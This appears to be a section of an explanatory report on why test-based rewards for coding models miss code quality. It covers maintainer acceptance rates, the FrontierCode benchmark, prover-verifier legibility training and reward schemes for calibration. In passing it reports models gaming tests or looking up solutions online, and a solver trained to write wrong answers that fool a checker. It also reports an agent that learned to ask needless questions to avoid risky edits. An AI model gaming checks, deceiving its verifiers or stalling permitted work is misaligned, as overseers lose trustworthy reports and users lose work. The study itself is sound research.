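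The same maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% counts as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' benchmark scores were about 24 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates.

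Any claim about accuracy depends on why maintainers rejected the patches. Some patches that passed the tests did not fix the reported fault or broke other code, so they were false accepts in the ordinary sense. Others worked but were badly written. The newer Claude models had fewer serious faults, and more of their remaining problems concerned only code quality. GPT-5 was notably weaker on code quality. METR also found weak signs that acceptance by maintainers was rising more slowly than test scores, but these signs faded when it counted only the leading model of each period.

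METR does not regard the result as a limit on what models can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also resolve many of the complaints. The newest model tested was from 2025.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, tried to turn maintainers' standards into a benchmark. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. They marked some requirements as blockers, and a patch that misses any blocker scores zero. At launch in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The benchmark comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent.

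In one task, a project's maintainer wanted all warnings to go through a single new function and had made this a blocker. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The output was identical, so no test of the output could detect the difference. But if someone later changed where the function sends its messages, only the first line of these warnings would go to the new destination.

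Models have improved on this kind of task too. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main* lists a score of 54.6 for Claude Opus 5.5 on the hardest 100 tasks in October 2026. That score is from a revised version of the benchmark, so it isn't directly comparable with the 34.3% at launch. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, any run flagged for looking up a solution online gets zero in the revised version.

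### Correct answers that people can't follow

Rewarding a model only for correct answers does not train it to make its work easy to check. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner et al., 2024) found that this kind of reward could make a model's written solutions to school mathematics problems harder to follow.

Adding a smaller model as a checker restored clarity. The solver learned to write correct solutions that the checker accepted and, in a separate role, wrong solutions that fooled it, while the checker learned to tell them apart. As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the solutions meant to be helpful and worse at judging those meant to deceive. The clearer solver gained less accuracy than one trained for correctness alone.

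Unclear code causes the most trouble during maintenance, because people must work out what a function does before they can change it safely.

### Rewards for guessing

Right-or-wrong rewards also encourage a model to guess when it is uncertain. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) repeats an argument from Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks give zero both to a wrong answer and to "I don't know". If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ on average and saying "I don't know" earns nothing, so the model should always guess. The same holds in RLVR when the reward is 1 or 0. An agent that reports that a task is impossible gets the same reward as one that submits broken code, and less than one that passes by gaming the tests.

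A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one costs $c$ and abstaining earns 0, answering pays only when

$$p-(1-p)\,c>0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3, when it is more than 75% sure. Too large a penalty can make the model too cautious, as Cursor found when its agent learned to ask questions to avoid risky edits.

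A reward can also score the confidence that a model states. Let $y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $q$ be the stated confidence. Subtracting the squared error, known as the Brier score, gives

$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

The average reward is highest when $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$, so it rises both when the model is right more often and when its stated confidence is more accurate. A model that is right 30% of the time gets an average reward of −0.4 if it states 100% confidence and 0.09 if it states 30%. The ordinary reward averages 0.3 in both cases. The choice of score matters because, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense explain, the more common calibration error can reach zero if a model gives its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust.

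For code, such a reward would teach the model to predict test results. In the earlier example with weak tests, a third of the passing programs were wrong. A model that predicted the test results perfectly would assign full confidence to every passing program, including the wrong ones.

The arithmetic behind the argument about guessing is sound, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense ran no experiments, so they haven't shown how much real training changes a model's behaviour. The mixed results for Mellum 2 on questions with false premises don't settle that question either. Better evidence would be easy to collect, since most benchmarks already record whether each answer is right. Yet the two researchers found no calibration results in nine recent reports on major models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, although OpenAI had published them for GPT-4.

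### Adding other aims to the reward

If tests leave out readability or style, a developer can add a score for these to the reward. Suppose program A is dense but passes all three tests, and a judge gives it 0.2 for quality. Program B is tidy and gets 0.9 for quality, but passes only two of the tests. With partial credit for tests, simply adding the scores gives A 1.2 and B 1.57, so training favours the wrong program. If quality counts only after a program has passed every test, A still gets 1.2 and B gets nothing. FrontierCode's blockers work this way. Like any all-or-nothing rule, this gives a weak signal on hard problems.

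Ouyang, Qian and colleagues tried adding their five automatic rewards together. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the sum of all five gave a HumanEval score of 0.909, just below the 0.915 from test results alone. Leaving out similarity to a reference solution gave 0.308 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 0.291 for tests alone, but HumanEval+ fell from 0.854 to 0.805. For DiffuCoder, every combination scored below the untrained model on all three benchmarks.

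Introducing the rewards one at a time mostly avoided this damage. DiffuCoder's best staged run beat the untrained model on three of the five benchmarks, though its LiveCodeBench score rose only from 0.134 to 0.138, too small a difference to mean much. DiffuCoder's large losses, however, suggest that adding a harmless-looking reward can undo the benefit of a good one.

### What better tests can and cannot fix

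More varied inputs would catch program C, and hidden tests that combine features would catch many of the faults in SpecBench. Tests that accept any valid output would reduce false rejections. Lu and colleagues use a language model to adapt the tests to each program's function names and error messages. They also run an agent's own tests on the original, faulty code to check that those tests fail. Developers can remove leaked solutions and stop agents from editing the tests. These fixes take effort, but each fault has a definite right answer that a machine can check once someone notices the fault.

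Some questions of taste also fit this pattern, such as line length or whether a patch touches unrelated files. It is much harder to specify in advance what makes a design easy to extend or an explanation clear. FrontierCode uses a language model with written instructions to judge these qualities, so a model in training might again learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly.

People also have to decide what the tests should require. When a test conflicts with a written description, running the code can't show which one the developer meant. The engineers in OpenAI's audit sometimes disagreed about whether a task was fair, even when they could see the reference solution.

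Models can take over part of this work, but late in 2026 they were still weak at the part that needs the most judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Test-based rewards therefore still rely on human judgement, but people use it before training starts to decide what a correct answer has to do, rather than to rate each answer.
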